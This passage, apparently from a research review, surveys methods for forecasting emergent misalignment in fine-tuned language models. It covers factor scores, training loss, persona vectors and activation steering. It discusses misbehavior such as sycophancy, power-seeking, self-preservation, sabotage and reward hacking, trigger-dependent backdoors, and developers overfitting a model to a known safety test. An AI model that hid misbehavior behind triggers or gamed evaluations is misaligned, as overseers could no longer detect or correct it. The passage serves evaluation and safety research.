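If the panel were large enough to estimate both perfectly, an ordinary regression of reward hacking on the other three scores would give the same forecasts as the factor score. In a small panel, the factor model may do slightly better because it estimates fewer parameters. It could help more when there are several factors, because an average hides the difference between a deceptive fine-tune and a dangerously helpful one. The uneven profiles in EMERGE suggest that such differences exist.

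Some predictors require no behavior tests. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its emergent misalignment. Size could therefore help someone choose a base model, but it can't distinguish between fine-tunes of the same base model, which are all the same size. Good behavior before fine-tuning seems to offer little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), some of the four models started out much less misaligned than others, but all four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets.

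Training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training data, is another possible predictor. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning schedules. The resulting models with lower loss tended to be more misaligned. The correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions. Within one dataset, then, loss is a good measure of how much the model has absorbed. It is less likely to work across datasets, because some kinds of text are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to harm.

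### Designing a fair test

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide a good template, although they forecast from training data rather than factor scores. They fine-tuned 17 models on subsets of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, each with 200 multiple-choice questions. They counted a misbehavior as having emerged if it rose significantly and by more than harmless training would explain. Their forecaster is a logistic regression that combines how often the misbehavior emerged in other fine-tunes, how often the target model chose bad answers before training, and a language model's ratings of the dataset.

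The final test used nine held-out datasets and the five most capable models, which were also held out, so each of the 426 test cases paired a new model with new data. Related datasets stayed in the same split. Six of the nine came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with different amounts of sycophantic advice mixed in. If some of these had been in the training set, the forecaster could have succeeded by recognizing near-copies. A panel of public fine-tunes has the same problem when one person has uploaded many versions of a project.

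The table shows the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case in which the misbehavior emerged above a random case in which it didn't (guessing would score 0.5). The middle column compares only cases with the same misbehavior, and the last column compares only cases with the same dataset.

| Information used | All cases | Same misbehavior | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the misbehavior emerged elsewhere | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
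| Also the model's rate before training | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| Also a rating of how broadly the data corrupt | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

The accuracy in the first row is respectable when all cases are pooled, but no better than guessing when the comparison is limited to one misbehavior. Knowing which misbehaviors emerge more often improves the pooled result, but the column means μ in a factor model already contain that information. A fair test of factor scores should therefore measure accuracy separately for each behavior and count only the improvement over μ.

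The last row is what one would expect if datasets differed mainly in how much general misbehavior they cause. The broad rating, a single number per dataset, correlated at 0.79 with how many kinds of misbehavior emerged. Adding ratings specific to each misbehavior did not improve the forecasts. But those ratings correlated at 0.97 with the broad one, so the language model may just have been unable to predict which misbehavior a dataset would cause.

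Chen and colleagues did not hold out any behaviors, and they leave that to future work. With factor scores, the natural test is to hide some behaviors of each held-out fine-tune and predict them from the rest. The panel would still include the hidden behaviors, because the evaluator needs it to estimate their loadings. The evaluator could only guess a loading for a behavior that nobody measured in the panel.

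The analyst also has to choose the number of factors and the short test without looking at the held-out data, and an unrepresentative validation set can mislead that choice. Chen and colleagues' validation set contained new datasets but only the weaker models. On that set, more flexible methods scored up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger held-out models, they scored only 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. Leaving out one whole model at a time had correctly favored logistic regression. A single split can also mislead, since the forecaster's accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits.

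Finally, at least some of the hidden behaviors should be in a different format from the short test, because a forecaster that predicts a test well can evidently be of little use for predicting conversations. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, and misbehavior on the multiple-choice questions fell in all four models they retrained. They then had an automated auditor hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning its behavior was from 1 to 10. The version trained on filtered data averaged 2.91, which is not clearly different from the 2.95 averaged by the version trained on everything.

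### The closest study so far

No published study appears to have used the factor scores of new fine-tunes to predict their untested behaviors. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three models (Qwen3.5-9B, its version without chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) toward each of 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation. They did this with system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. They then measured how much the other traits changed, which they call spillover.

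In a factor analysis of 19 of the traits, with 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as rows, the same three factors appeared in all three models, with a congruence of at least 0.92. The first combines narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, the second contrasts care for the user with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

This is the best evidence so far that loadings can carry over from one base model to another. It is weaker evidence about fine-tunes because many of the rows are prompted models. When Hunter and colleagues used only the models fine-tuned to show more of a trait, 14 to 18 per base model, parallel analysis supported just one or two factors.

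The researchers compared predictors of the spillover from fine-tuning, but did not use the factors to forecast it. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the actual spillover.

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
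| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The average spillover from training on other traits, which is essentially μ, predicts as well as a system prompt does, even though it ignores which trait the training targeted. Much of the effect of fine-tuning was apparently the same whatever the data contained. In the chat version of Qwen, this common drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model without chat training and the chat model, as if fine-tuning were undoing some of the chat training. The factor analysis excludes the drift because Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average first, so a good forecast would need both the drift and the factors.

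The forecast from human traits is the closest the study comes to a factor-based forecast. Claude assigned each trait loadings on six factors taken from research on human personality, and predicted more spillover between traits with similar loadings. Loadings estimated from language models could well do better than 0.32. Hunter and colleagues published their data, so someone could estimate loadings from the two Qwen models, hide half the traits of each Nemotron fine-tune, and forecast the hidden half from the rest.

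Such a forecast would still miss some important changes, including changes in self-preservation, which only a direct test would detect. The trait's average loading on each of the three factors was at most 0.07 in absolute value, so its forecast would always be close to the panel mean. Yet harmless-looking training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait. Training models to claim sentience raised it by 1.10 standard deviations (measured across individual answers on a log-odds scale).

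### Predictors from training data and activations

Someone with the training data can try to forecast misbehavior before training. The simplest method is to have a language model read the data, but this works poorly. The best of the 17 models Chen and colleagues tried scored 0.653 on their benchmark. Showing three of these forecasters how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data raised their scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. This agrees with the top row of Hunter and colleagues' table. An evaluator with a small budget might learn more by training one cheap model on the new dataset than by building a panel.

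Other methods use activations. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced. A persona vector is the average difference in a model's activations between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. To screen a dataset, the researchers measured how far the activations for its answers were shifted along the persona vector, relative to those for the model's own answers to the same prompts. The larger the shift, the more the trait increased after fine-tuning. They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on eight datasets. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same measurement can flag individual training examples that content filters miss.

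This approach needs no panel, but it forecasts only traits that already have a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*) could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the standard way, because the model refused to write the evil answers. A vector from a fine-tuned variant did work. A projection onto one trait's vector might also partly measure how much training changes the model in general. In an earlier experiment with 24 fine-tunes of one Qwen model, Hunter and colleagues found that every pair had shifted the activations in partly the same direction, and the shared part made up about half of each shift.

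Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulate the training instead in *From Data to Behavior*. They average the activations that a dataset produces in the model before fine-tuning, add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and use the answers to predict how the fine-tuned model would behave. Four of their datasets carried a hidden preference, such as one for pandas, even though people and language models had removed every visible reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred thing or, in the last two rows, gave unsafe answers.

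| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |

The method impressively detects a preference that no reader could see, but its forecast for Reagan was far too low, and its forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the one with the best result. An evaluator couldn't do this when making a forecast, because nobody can identify the best multiple before training the model.

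Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test prompt before fine-tuning, then used them in a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to that prompt would be. On prompts left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance. The lower figures came from a model trained on insecure code and the higher ones from a model trained on risky financial advice.

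These figures concern which prompts go badly within one fine-tune. The regression has to be fitted to scores from the fine-tuned model itself, so it can't predict which fine-tunes will go badly. After a short test, though, an evaluator could fit it to the prompts already scored and use it to choose the next ones.

### Where forecasts would fail

Rare behaviors are hard to predict with any method that learns from a panel of fine-tunes. Suppose fine-tunes of a model sabotage a user's work once in 10,000 conversations. That would mean 100 cases in a million conversations, but a test with 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of catching at least one. In a panel of 100 fine-tunes, only about five would show the behavior, once each, which is too little data to estimate its loading. The panel would therefore contain almost no evidence of how much a high score for milder misbehavior raises the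 odds of sabotage. If each unit on the factor multiplied those odds by e (2.72), for example, a fine-tune at 2.11 would sabotage work about eight times in 10,000 conversations. Scenarios that make sabotage more tempting would produce more cases, but the loadings would then describe behavior in those scenarios.

Misbehavior can also depend on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled the training data. If the test prompts don't contain the trigger, even the fit check would give no warning. Domingues and colleagues point out that some methods of preventing emergent misalignment only hide it behind such a trigger, so evaluators may be most likely to miss misbehavior in models that somebody has tried to fix. One precaution is to run the short test twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts in the style of the fine-tune's training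 data, and to treat the two scores as separate columns in the panel. This would not find a trigger unrelated to the rest of the data, such as a secret password.

A new fine-tune may also be of a kind that the panel lacks. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on answers that were appropriate in their original context. One dataset covered farming and animal breeding, where people routinely select animals by sex. After training on it, the models gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about equality between men and women, up from at most 3.4%. After training on another dataset, about sharing research data and open-source code, they gave misaligned answers to 12% to 31% of questions about users' privacy, up from at most 2.4%.

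None of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study. A factor score from general questions would have been close to average, and the fit would have been good. Reading the data would probably not have helped either, since a judge had already removed the few misaligned examples. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably prevent the problem.

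Bakman and colleagues found that, before training, the model already represented the affected questions much like the questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two changed during training. These results suggest that an evaluator could search a large collection of sensitive questions for the ones closest to a new fine-tune's training data and add them to the short test. The added questions would have no loadings from the panel, so they would work only as direct tests.

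The last problem arises when developers know what the short test contains. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training after each failed test can overfit to those tests. In the four-score example, suppose a fine-tune is at 2 on the factor. Its developer trains it until deception, harmful advice and sycophancy all fall to the panel's mean, but the factor stays at 2. The estimated factor score is then 0, with a perfect fit, and the forecast for reward hacking is also 0. The expected reward hacking score is still 1.0.

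An evaluator could guard against this by keeping some tests secret, but one would not be enough, because a score 1.0 above the forecast is ordinary when the standard deviation is 0.90. With four secret tests that each have a loading of 0.5, the average score would still be expected to be 1.0 above the forecast, but its standard deviation would be only 0.50. A gap of two standard deviations is suspicious in one fine-tune. If it recurred across several fine-tunes from the same developer, it would be strong evidence that the developer had trained for the test.
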